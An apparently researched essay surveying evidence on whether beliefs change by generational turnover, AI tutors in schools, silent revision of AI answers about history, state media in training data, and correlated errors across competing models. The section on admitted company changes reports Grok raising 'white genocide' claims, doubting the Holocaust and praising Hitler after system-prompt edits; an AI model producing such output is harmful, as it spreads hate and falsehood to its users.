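Darwin also didn't expect to convince experienced naturalists, and wrote in *On the Origin of Species* (1859) that he looked to young ones instead. David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested this in *Planck's Principle* (1978). According to Hektoen International, they followed the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859 to 1869. They found that age had little to do with who accepted that species evolve.

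The test included only people who put their views in writing, who may not be typical. It also covered only whether species evolve at all, and many biologists who accepted that still doubted natural selection, Darwin's explanation for it, until the 1930s. Even so, ten years is too short for most of a profession to die, so most of the scientists who changed their minds did so in mid-career.

Planck's remark fits geologists even less well. *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?* (Sobchuk and Beheim, 2025) describes a study in which older geologists accepted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones, arguably because their jobs were secure, while a young geologist who backed the wrong theory could lose a career. Sobchuk and Beheim call the evidence on Planck's claim mixed, partly because some researchers measure the arrival of new people and others the departure of old ones.

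Young scientists do seem more willing to work with new ideas. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, which covers nearly all biomedical articles since 1946, finds that papers by younger researchers are more likely to build on recent ideas, especially when a young first author works with an experienced senior author. So older scientists may accept a new theory as readily as younger ones but leave most of the work on it to others.

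### When a star scientist dies

A field can also change after an eminent scientist dies, even if nobody changes their mind. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at an average age of 61, while still active in research. The researchers used an algorithm to identify the 3,076 small subfields these scientists had worked in, based on keywords and the words in titles and abstracts. They compared these subfields with about 31,000 similar ones whose eminent scientists were still alive.

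After a star's death, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%, which made up for the loss within five years. The additional papers were unusually influential. The number of non-collaborators' papers in the most cited 1% of their year rose by about 38%, while the number in the least cited quarter didn't rise.

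The people who moved in were mostly outsiders who had hardly published in the subfield, though they weren't necessarily new to science. Few of the stars could have used control over funding or journals to keep them out. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge federal grant applications, and another three edited journals. The effect was largest where the star had been most eminent, so Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders preferred not to challenge a famous scientist.

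This supports only part of what Planck said. The newcomers drew on more recent work from outside the subfield, but they mostly didn't overturn its accepted views. Nobody measured whether the star's old allies changed their minds. An assistant trained on a star's papers (an average of 138 in this sample) might prolong the star's influence, much as old text can prolong outdated medical advice, but it could also help an outsider learn enough about the subfield to enter it.

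### How settled are adults' values?

A society's average opinion on a moral question can change even if nobody is persuaded, because older people die and younger people with different views replace them. This is called cohort replacement. Fiction seems to have changed largely in this way. Sobchuk and Beheim traced the topics of 23,162 books published between 1850 and 1940 and found that turnover among authors explained more of the change in topics than individual authors switching topics did.

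The best evidence about opinions comes from asking the same people repeatedly. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) used American surveys that asked people the same questions three times, two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. Suppose someone answers yes the first time and no the second. If they have really changed their mind, they'll probably say no again. If they misread the question or were in an odd mood, they'll drift back towards their usual answer, and the first answer will predict the third as well as the second does.

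One of the 183 questions and scales asked whether a woman pregnant from rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all these changes had been temporary, about half of the 257, or 129 people, would have repeated their new answer in the third interview. The actual number was 147. Kiley and Vaisey count the difference of 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as evidence of lasting change.

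That is probably an undercount. If 37 people had truly changed their minds and the other 220 had split evenly, the total would also be 147. But 37 people is still only 1.6% of the sample. About 40% of the questions showed no sign of lasting change, and by Kiley and Vaisey's count no question showed lasting change in more than 5% of people. On the minority of questions where age clearly mattered, the people who changed were mostly young.

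Even if only 1.6% of adults changed their minds every two years, all in the same direction, opinion would move by 16 points in twenty years. The method also misses shifts in which everybody moves the same way at once, which is how some moral changes happen, and each person's answers spanned only four years. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), which draws on six longer-running surveys, points to growing evidence that people's attitudes change after major life transitions.

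### Same-sex marriage

All six questions about gay rights in Kiley and Vaisey's study showed some lasting change. American support for same-sex marriage rose by 33 points between 1996 and 2015, according to Gallup, and cohort replacement can't explain all of that rise. If new adults replace about 1.5% of the adult population each year, they replace 28.5% of it in 19 years. Even if everyone who died had opposed same-sex marriage and everyone who came of age had supported it, replacement would have added only 28.5 points, and the actual differences between generations were smaller than that.

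*Decomposing Trends in Attitudes Toward Gay Marriage*, by the sociologist Dawn Baunach (2011), examines an earlier part of the rise in support for same-sex marriage, from 1988 to 2006. It estimates how much support grew among people born in the same year and how much it differed between people born in different years. About two thirds of the increase came from change within these birth cohorts, and about a third came from younger cohorts replacing older ones. In a 2013 Pew survey of Americans, 28% of those who supported same-sex marriage said they had changed their minds, most often citing that they knew somebody gay.

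Planck's remark therefore fits some values much better than others. It fits badly when an issue is constantly in the news and people discover that it concerns their own friends or children. People rarely have personal ties to the animals they eat, so changes in attitudes to eating meat may depend more on new generations.

### What a tutor does to the arithmetic

Suppose 20% of the people who leave the adult population each year support some new moral view, and 70% of those who enter it do. If 1.5% of adults are replaced each year, support rises by 0.015 × (70 − 20), or 0.75 percentage points a year. Now suppose every child has the same AI tutor, and its cautious answers keep support among new adults at 45%. Support then rises by 0.015 × (45 − 20), or 0.375 percentage points a year, half as fast.

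If adults never change their minds, support for a new view can't rise above its level among people entering the population. A view held by 70% of entrants eventually gets a majority, but one held by 45% never does. This limit may matter more than the slower pace of change.

If persuasion among adults adds a point a year in both cases, support rises by 1.75 points a year without the tutor and 1.375 with it, which is only about a fifth slower. The assumed effect of the tutor is also very large. To lower support among entrants from 70% to 45%, it would have to determine the adult opinion of one child in four, despite everything they hear from friends, films and their phones. A tutor could also speed up the change. If it raised support among entrants to 90%, the yearly rise before counting persuasion would go from 0.75 points to 1.05.

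### One voice, or a way round the local ones

Without AI tutors, pupils often don't get a free exchange of ideas. In a 2007 survey of American biology teachers by Michael Berkman and Eric Plutzer, about 13% explicitly promoted creationism and around 60% avoided taking a clear position on evolution, though teaching has since improved. A pupil in one of those classes could ask an AI tutor about fossils and get a direct answer. A teenager whose parents think homosexuality is a sickness could ask about that privately. Some parents would object to AI tutors giving children this access.

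Teachers are also slow to replace. Someone who trained in 1990 may still be teaching in 2030 what they learned in training, whereas a developer can update an AI tutor for a whole country at once. If teachers are part of the reason new ideas take a generation to spread, AI tutors could help them spread sooner.

But the slow turnover of teachers has an advantage. Thousands of teachers make different mistakes, and a few of them hold views that most of their colleagues consider eccentric. A pupil who meets one may become the next Benjamin Lay, or just a slightly unusual adult. With one tutor, a whole year group gets the same emphasis and the same omissions, so much more depends on whoever sets its default answers. (William MacAskill has raised a more extreme possibility, that people able to design their successors could end generational change altogether.)

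### Tutors already in schools

Estonia was early to bring AI into its schools. In February 2025 the government announced AI Leap, a programme planned to start that September with 20,000 pupils in the tenth and eleventh grades and to add 38,000 in 2026, including pupils at vocational schools. A foundation backed by the state and private companies runs it, and OpenAI agreed to supply a version of ChatGPT for schools. The organisers wanted an assistant that asks pupils guiding questions instead of doing their homework.

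El Salvador's plan is larger. In December 2025 the government and Elon Musk's company xAI announced that they would bring xAI's assistant, Grok, to more than a million pupils in over 5,000 public schools within two years. Five months earlier, Grok had praised Hitler in public posts. Greece began with a ChatGPT pilot in 20 secondary schools.

In March 2025 South Korea introduced AI textbooks for mathematics, English and computing, which private publishers wrote and the education ministry approved. Teachers and parents complained, and in August the National Assembly took away their status as official textbooks, which left schools free not to use them. A country can evidently withdraw such a programme within months, at least while schools still have paper textbooks.

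In all these countries the state still decides the curriculum, but the developer's post-training determines most of a general assistant's default answers, and either the state or the developer might write the standing instructions. A ministry can't read everything an assistant will tell pupils before approving it, as it can with a textbook. To find out what a million pupils will be told when they ask whether their government is honest, it has to rely on testing samples and on the developer's assurances.

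### What happens to pupils' beliefs

There appears to be no published evidence on whether months with an AI tutor change pupils' moral or political beliefs. Researchers have mostly measured test results. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish pupils different kinds of help with mathematics. Pupils who had used an ordinary chatbot did 17% worse in a later exam without it than pupils who had never had one. A version that gave hints largely avoided this harm.

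The closest evidence comes from changes to ordinary lessons. *Evolution vs. Creationism in the Classroom* (Benjamin Arold, 2024) compared neighbouring year groups in American states that had expanded or reduced the teaching of evolution. Pupils who were taught more about evolution were more likely to believe in it as adults, but they were no less religious and their politics didn't change. *Curriculum and Ideology* (Davide Cantoni and colleagues, 2017) studied new politics textbooks that Chinese provinces introduced in different years. Students who had used them thought better of China's government and were more sceptical of free markets, but the evidence that they behaved differently was mixed.

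What a school teaches can change students' beliefs, including their political beliefs when the lessons are about politics. Most conversations with an AI tutor will presumably be about subjects like algebra and essay structure, which gives the tutor less opportunity to change beliefs than a politics textbook has. But a tutor, unlike a textbook, can answer a teenager's private questions at any hour.

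Families limit how much schools can change children's beliefs. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found in *Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany* (2015) that Germans who grew up under the Nazis were still much more antisemitic half a century later than those born before or after them. But Nazi schooling had worked best in districts that had already voted for antisemitic parties before the First World War. If AI tutors are similar, they will be better at strengthening what children hear at home than at contradicting it.

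## Who can change what AI says about the past, and would anyone notice?

A ministry that adopts an AI tutor can test what the tutor tells pupils today. But if parents ask in five years what it used to tell pupils about a war or a massacre, the ministry may be unable to find out, because the developer could have changed the tutor many times without keeping a public record of its old answers.

### Editions, page histories and answers

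Printed books are hard to revise. In 1954 the publishers of the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* asked subscribers to cut out the article on Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief whom Stalin's successors had recently executed, and sent them new pages that included a long article on the Bering Sea. Libraries abroad kept the old pages, so historians can still read both versions.

Wikipedia's articles change constantly, but its software keeps nearly every old version, with the time of each change and the account that made it. Administrators can hide a version, usually because it contains libel or private information, but a public log shows that they did so. These records don't guarantee that an article is right, but a reader who suspects that somebody has rewritten the history of a battle can use them to check in a few minutes.

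Users can keep their own conversations with an AI system, but there is no public copy to compare them with. The system also writes a new answer each time, so two people who ask the same question on the same day may get different answers. In *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*, Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran (2025) had 13 models judge 14 disputed statements with a yes or no. Over four identical runs, the models gave the same answer every time in only 75 to 81% of cases, depending on the language. So a different answer isn't evidence by itself that anybody changed the model.

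### How an answer can change

A developer can change an answer about the past by retraining the model on different text, altering its post-training, editing the system prompt or changing which sources it retrieves. The developer can also retire the model and move its users to a successor, after which outsiders can no longer check what the old model would have answered. Answers based on retrieved web pages can change even if the developer does nothing, because whoever runs a website can edit or delete a page.

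*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of change that providers make to AI models. In version drift, the provider keeps the same model behind a name but changes how it delivers that model. In product drift, the provider puts a different model behind the name or removes the model altogether. Providers reserve the right to do both, and if they announce changes at all, they do so in documents they can edit later. An outside test can therefore go out of date without its results showing it.

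Researchers have documented some changes in AI answers. Lingjiao Chen and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023, and the results on mathematics, sensitive questions and code differed greatly between the two months. OpenAI never explained what it had changed. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) put the same scripted political conversations to Grok 3 and Grok 4.3. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers, both to the first question and to the first message pressing it for a position. The positions the two releases did take also differed. Grok 3 is no longer available, so nobody can repeat the test.

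Other changes are only suspected. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) measured how strongly GPT-4o's judgements influenced the preferences of other AI agents. The same dated version of GPT-4o averaged 1.18 on this measure over eight runs in May 2026 and scored zero in all eight runs in June. The study calls a silent update "the only plausible explanation". That may well be right, but an exact zero in every run could also come from a technical fault.

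Smaller shifts are even harder to explain. For *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), researchers asked chatbots the same questions over 25 days. Every model's scores differed more from one day to the next than between two runs on the same day. After 25 days, the scores that Gemini and three Claude set-ups gave presidential actions had moved by 0.46 to 0.62 points, less than the 0.67 to 0.88 points separating them from other models on a single day. The developers may have updated the models, or the chatbots may have found new articles on the web. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) found that one model's opinions also changed between successive versions, for reasons outsiders couldn't determine.

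### Accurate facts, different opinions

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested whether it matters who writes a summary of the past if the facts are right. They had 1,912 people, roughly representative of the American population, each read about two events. One was the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for five days. The other was the 1968 demand by students in the Third World Liberation Front for courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour, after which universities set up Ethnic Studies departments.

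Each participant read one of four versions, chosen at random. One came from Wikipedia, and GPT-4o wrote the other three. For the default version, the researchers told it to act as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they first gave it matching opinions from survey data. All the AI summaries were factually accurate. Participants then gave their views on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate and whether school curricula should promote social justice. The researchers scored these views from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

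| Version read | Average opinion | Effect compared with Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 more liberal |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 more liberal |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | 0.13 more conservative |

The default summaries moved opinion by 0.1 points, equivalent to one reader in ten moving by one point. Even this small effect looks a little fragile. When Shu and colleagues analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, they detected no effect of the default version in any group, and a further analysis moderately favoured there being none, which would mean no effect overall. The liberal version moved all three groups by about 0.2 points, whereas the conservative version had a clear effect only on conservatives.

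Wikipedia has its own slant, so the experiment shows that the two sources differ, but not which is closer to neutral. It covered only two events and one model from 2024, though GPT-4o also tended to give other similar events a liberal framing. The researchers think the effects "could compound" in frequent chatbot users, according to AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias*, but they didn't test this.

The 0.31-point gap between the liberal and conservative versions matters more for silent revision, because a developer who switched an assistant from one framing to the other could move its readers' opinions by about that much. A fact-checker would find no false sentences.

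People may resist a slant better once they know about it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's arguments persuaded them less if the researchers had first warned them that it favoured the other party. A label that only identifies a message as AI-written doesn't have this effect, according to *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*.

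### Government rules about history

China has the most detailed rules. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require public AI services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values". The *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard in effect since November 2025, sets out how developers should comply. They should reject any source of training data if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy", which includes content that harms the national image. They should also keep a list of at least 10,000 filtering keywords and update it weekly.

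A developer can't meet the standard by having its model refuse to discuss history. The test questions must include at least 500 that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, some of them about China's history and its "heroic martyrs". The weekly keyword updates mean that the limits on an answer could change often without users knowing. (The American translators of the standard doubt that officials can enforce its stricter parts.)

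Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, including events and people that China censors. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused 10 to 60% of the questions, with DeepSeek refusing about 36%. The five American models refused at most 2.8%. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6 to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist who contributed to nuclear weapons technology. That could have been an ordinary mistake, since models have often invented biographies.

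Chinese training text can't be the whole explanation for the refusals, because they depended more on which country a model came from than on whether the question was in Chinese or English. The gap between Chinese and American models was also much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics. The Chinese model that refused least, ChatGLM, came out before the 2023 rules took effect. But it also came from a university, and Pan and Xu caution that their comparison doesn't prove the rules caused the refusals.

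Censorship can get into the model itself as well as the company's website. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research finding that DeepSeek's R1 model censored its answers in several languages, and that the censorship carried over to models distilled from it. Models can also repeat official accounts of recent events. When asked whether China's zero-COVID policy had violated civil liberties, a later DeepSeek model called the policy scientifically based and timely, and the measures "necessary and justified", according to *DeepSeek for healthcare*.

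In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires the AI models the US government buys to be truth-seeking, including about history, and ideologically neutral. In December the White House budget office told agencies to put these requirements into contracts and to ask sellers for documentation. A company can meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing its system prompt, which would make some revisions easier to see. But the order also treats "systemic racism" as an ideological concept, though it would be hard to write a history of segregation without it.

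China's rules apply to every AI service offered to the public, and officials can shut down a service that breaks them. The American order applies only to government purchases, though a company may prefer to sell the same model to everyone. In both countries, the government has given itself a say in which accounts of the past count as accurate. No developer appears to have said publicly that it changed an answer about history because of the American order.

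### Changes that companies have admitted

In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini assistant from making images of people after it drew German soldiers of 1943 as Black and Asian. Google admitted that it had tuned the system to show a range of people without allowing for requests where that made no sense. The company was correcting a false picture of the past, and many other changes to what AI says about the past are also improvements.

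In May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and started publishing Grok's prompts. That same week, Grok expressed doubt that the Nazis had murdered six million Jews. In July xAI instructed Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that were well substantiated, and within days Grok was posting praise of Hitler. The public could see xAI delete that instruction, but the company later blamed other instructions, which it said an update had activated by mistake. The published prompt had therefore shown only part of the change.

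In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia of about 885,000 articles written by Grok. Some articles were almost word-for-word copies of Wikipedia's. Readers could suggest corrections but couldn't edit the articles. An AI encyclopedia can also influence the answers of other companies' chatbots when they retrieve its articles. In January 2026 the *Guardian* reported that ChatGPT had cited Grokipedia on several subjects, including a British historian who had testified against a Holocaust denier.

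People noticed the Gemini and Grok failures quickly because they were crude and public. They would probably have missed a change the size of the one in Shu and colleagues' experiment, so the known cases can't show how often developers revise answers about the past.

### State media in the training data

A government can also influence a model it doesn't control. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, and searched a public training dataset for long matching passages. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which was 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, about 3 to 24% contained matches. Only 12% of the matching documents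 came from known government or news websites, so a developer who excluded those sites would miss most of them.

Waight and colleagues then trained Llama 2, a Meta model that had seen little Chinese text, further on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. The original model answered that China was an autocracy, while the version trained on 64,000 articles answered that it was a democracy.

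Commercial models show a similar pattern. Research assistants compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to the same questions about China, without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time. Models were also tested on 37 countries whose national language is spoken mostly within that country. Where the press was less free, answers were more favourable to the government in that language than in English. This is a correlation, and the developers keep their training data secret. Messing, one of the researchers, later repeated the tests on current models and found the same pattern.

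Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, used the same classification for state media everywhere. They count Russia's RT and, since 2025, the American broadcaster Voice of America as state-controlled, and the BBC as independent. In English web data, controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The latest jump occurred mainly because independent outlets blocked the programs that collect training data. State media of all kinds made up only about 0.2% of English pages in 2025, so the effect on most English answers is presumably small. In Uyghur they made up 17.8%, more than half of it from controlled outlets. When Li and colleagues had models consult a country's state media about territorial disputes, the answers moved towards that country's claims.

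Developers who remove state media from training data also choose which accounts of the past a model learns. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the makers of a European model filtered out Russian state propaganda. They had good reason, because one pro-Russian network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to get them into AI models. A filter like this could also remove Russian accounts that aren't propaganda, but the developers documented theirs, so others can object.

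### The same question in other languages

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, asked 11 models in 12 languages who was responsible for 21 disputed inventions and discoveries. Only 4.6% of the nearly 76,000 answers named one person as the undisputed inventor and left out all rivals. But the language of the question affected which rivals appeared. Alexander Popov, whom Russians credit with inventing radio, appeared in 85% of answers to Russian questions and about half of answers in other languages. Asking in Chinese raised mentions of Bi Sheng, who printed with movable type four centuries before Gutenberg, by 19 percentage points. Alexander Graham Bell and Isaac Newton appeared almost every time in every language.

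The effect was larger for people their countries commemorate more heavily. Models could have picked this up from what people write in each language, without anyone arranging it. Cocu and colleagues found something similar with Romanian history. Answers in all four languages agreed almost completely that Romania's wartime regime was responsible for crimes in the Holocaust. But when asked in Russian whether Nicolae Ceaușescu's early contributions to Romanians' welfare were irrefutable, the models rarely gave the answer most common overall.

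These differences are a modest argument against lock-in, because the same model still contains several national versions of the past. But most people will never see the differences, because they ask in only one language.

### How to leave a record

Two screenshots of an assistant's answers, taken a year apart, are weak evidence that anyone has changed the model. Suppose a model mentions a massacre in 80% of its answers about a certain year. Even if nobody changes anything, one of two answers will mention it and the other won't 32% of the time. If the developer reduces the rate to 60% between the two screenshots, that figure rises only to 44%. But if somebody asks 100 times before the change and 100 times after, a fall from about 80 mentions to about 60 would be hard to attribute to chance.

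A useful archive would hold the main assistants' full answers to a fixed set of questions, asked many times, at regular intervals and in several languages. Each answer would include the date, the model's name and any sources it cited. Some questions would need to stay secret, because developers could otherwise adjust the answers to the known questions and leave the rest unchanged. Even then, the archive would miss subjects that nobody had thought to include, just as one started in 2018 would have had no question about zero-COVID.

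Dated model versions help researchers know which model they are testing, but only if the developer leaves each version unchanged, and only until the developer retires it. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights (the numbers set during training) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but outsiders can't use those weights to check an old answer. Anthropic and xAI also publish system prompts. Editing these prompts is the quickest way to change a model's answers, and the published text could reveal such edits if it were complete.

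Open weights are better evidence because a developer can't alter copies that other people have downloaded. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided, and anyone can still compare the two. Researchers can also examine such models' internal workings. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), strengthening one internal feature led a model to describe the Chinese government's actions in 1989 as aimed at "maintaining social stability and national unity". Methods like this might eventually find a slant that the questions in existing archives don't cover.

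But weights don't include the system prompt or the pages that a model retrieved. If a library kept R1's weights, historians in 2060 could see how the model tended to answer questions about 1989. They would need saved copies of the answers to learn what users of DeepSeek's app actually read in 2025.

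## Do many competing models give people different viewpoints?

If one company quietly changes its assistant's account of a massacre, people can still ask a rival's assistant, but this only helps if the rival's answer is independent. Ten newspapers that print the same agency report give readers only one account. Similarly, AI developers train on much of the same web text, use similar post-training methods, and sometimes train one model on another's answers, so there could be far fewer independent viewpoints than firms.

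Agreement between assistants is a concern when they make the same mistakes, since two assistants that are both right will naturally agree. Errors are correlated when different models make them on the same questions and in the same direction.

### When two models are both wrong

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, the two wrong answers matched 60% of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong answers would have produced 33%. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and usually ten answers per question, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

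Models from the same company tended to make the same mistakes. The more accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. People mostly use accurate models, so any assistants they compare could be the ones that share the most errors.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real CVs. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if every firm had ranked people at random. Random ranking is a very weak baseline, because some applicants presumably didn't suit the job and human recruiters would have rejected them too. Still, an applicant whom one model underrates may gain little by applying to other firms, and someone who gets a wrong answer from one assistant may likewise gain little by asking another.

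### Three forecasters worth little more than one

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each was about whether an event would happen, and the outcome was already known. A model's error was the probability it gave minus the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 across the three pairs, with an average of 0.77. A correlation of 0 would mean the errors were unrelated, and 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together.

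To see what this means, suppose *k* sources are equally good, each with error variance *σ*², and each pair of errors correlates at *ρ*. The average of their forecasts has an error variance of *σ*²[1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]/*k*. The average of *n* fully independent sources would have a variance of *σ*²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives

*n* = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*].

For three models whose errors correlate at 0.77, the formula gives 3/2.54, so consulting all three provides as much independent information as about 1.2 sources. Spiro puts the figure at about 1.3, but the formula gives that only for an unlimited number of models. According to earlier research that Spiro cites, human forecasters' errors usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.2, consulting three people provides as much independent information as 2.1 sources.

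But errors of this kind can correlate without a shared blind spot. Two people who correctly give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads will be off by 0.5 in the same direction on every toss. Their errors correlate perfectly, though neither has copied the other or made a mistake. Some of the 0.77 correlation must come from events that were hard to predict. The human range also comes from different questions.

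Some of the error looks shared and avoidable. All three models overestimated how likely events were, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and the correlation excludes this shared bias. The combined forecasts of Metaculus users had about half the squared error of the best model, though those users could follow the news while a question was open.

Spiro also looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, he compared the Metaculus users' combined forecast from before the launch with their first one after 1 February 2023. The forecasts had moved towards both the models' answers and what really happened. Once Spiro allowed for the movement towards what happened, the models' remaining influence was too small to distinguish from zero (p = 0.36).

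This is weak evidence that people resist the models' errors. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and Metaculus users are unusually skilled. The three models also came out in 2024 or later, so nobody could have consulted them in early 2023.

Across five topics, Spiro also found that the models overestimated most where Metaculus users had already overestimated before ChatGPT existed, especially on technology. Five topics are too few to establish much, but the models may well have learned these biases from what people write. If so, this result may matter more for lock-in than Spiro's firmer ones, because a person with a common misconception could ask three assistants and have all three confirm it.

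### The "Artificial Hivemind" dispute

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied requests with many good answers, such as writing a motto or a metaphor. They took 100 requests based on ones people had made to chatbots and collected 50 answers to each from every model, concentrating on 25 models. They compared the answers using software that turns texts into lists of numbers, which are similar when the texts have similar meanings. On a scale where identical texts score 1, answers from different models to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, while randomly paired answers to different requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2.

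Some of the overlaps were word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a phone case. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly wrote that time is a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models and collected new ones from 15 others. They object mainly to the comparison with random pairs, which Jiang and colleagues describe as only a guide to the scale. Any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored about 0.7 for similarity, and 20 to 32% scored above 0.8, the level at which Jiang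 and colleagues saw convergence. In the original study, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8 even with a setting meant to increase variety. That share is two to three times as high, so part of the effect remains under the fairer comparison.

They also had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 90% of the original models' answers and 80% of the new models' answers. The weaver appeared in 3% and 14%, respectively, and many other comparisons were rarer. "Time" was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

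Neither team measured how similar people's answers are to each other, and people have been comparing time to a river since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them. They conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish a hivemind, and leave open whether there is one.

I think the critics are right about the measurement, but their own figures aren't very reassuring. Somebody who asks a second assistant for a metaphor about time will probably get a river again. But a shared metaphor is weak evidence of a shared moral view, and the largest group of requests was for creative writing.

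### How much agreement should we expect?

A similar objection applies to the multiple-choice results. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that no amount of agreement is excessive in itself, because that depends on how much agreement the researcher expected. (Nikhil Garg worked on both this paper and Kim and colleagues'.)

Suppose two models each get 70% of questions right. If their results were independent, both would be right on 49% of questions and both wrong on 9%, so they would match 58% of the time. But suppose half the questions are easy, and each model gets 95% of them right, while half are hard, and each gets 45% right. Each model still scores 70%, but they match on 90.5% of the easy questions and 50.5% of the hard ones, which averages 70.5%. That is 12.5 percentage points higher than in the first calculation, even though neither model has influenced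 the other.

When Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty in this way, much of the excess agreement on both leaderboards disappeared, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative. But researchers have to infer which questions are hard from how many models get them wrong. If every model has learned the same falsehood, the question will look hard, and the method will attribute their agreement to difficulty instead of shared error. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed almost uncorrelated, but the correlation reappeared as other companies' models were added. They conclude that some shared error remains on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where models cluster by family and contributor, and that the Helm data are inconclusive.

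They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any agreement between models. Whoever measures agreement therefore has to decide which causes the baseline should account for, and that decision depends on what the measurement is for. A person who asks two assistants is equally misled whether both are wrong because the question is hard or because they learned from the same text. The cause matters to anyone trying to fix the problem, since hard questions call for better evidence, while models that learned from the same text need different sources.

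### Counting claims

The studies so far don't show whether AI answers are becoming more or less varied. In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025, revised August 2026), Wright, Masud and colleagues compared 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025. They gave every model 200 differently worded requests, such as one for an essay, on each of 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop. Another model split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims, and software grouped the claims that meant the same thing.

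Simply counting the groups would give a claim that appeared once as much weight as one that appeared a thousand times. Wright and colleagues therefore used a measure from ecology, where it describes how varied the species in a habitat are. If *p*ᵢ is the share of all claims that belong to group *i*, the effective number of claims is

*D* = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ).

If a model makes four claims equally often, *D* is 4. If it makes one of them 70% of the time and the other three 10% of the time each, *D* falls to about 2.6, meaning its answers are roughly as varied as if it chose evenly among 2.6 claims. A model with twice the *D* gives answers that are twice as varied.

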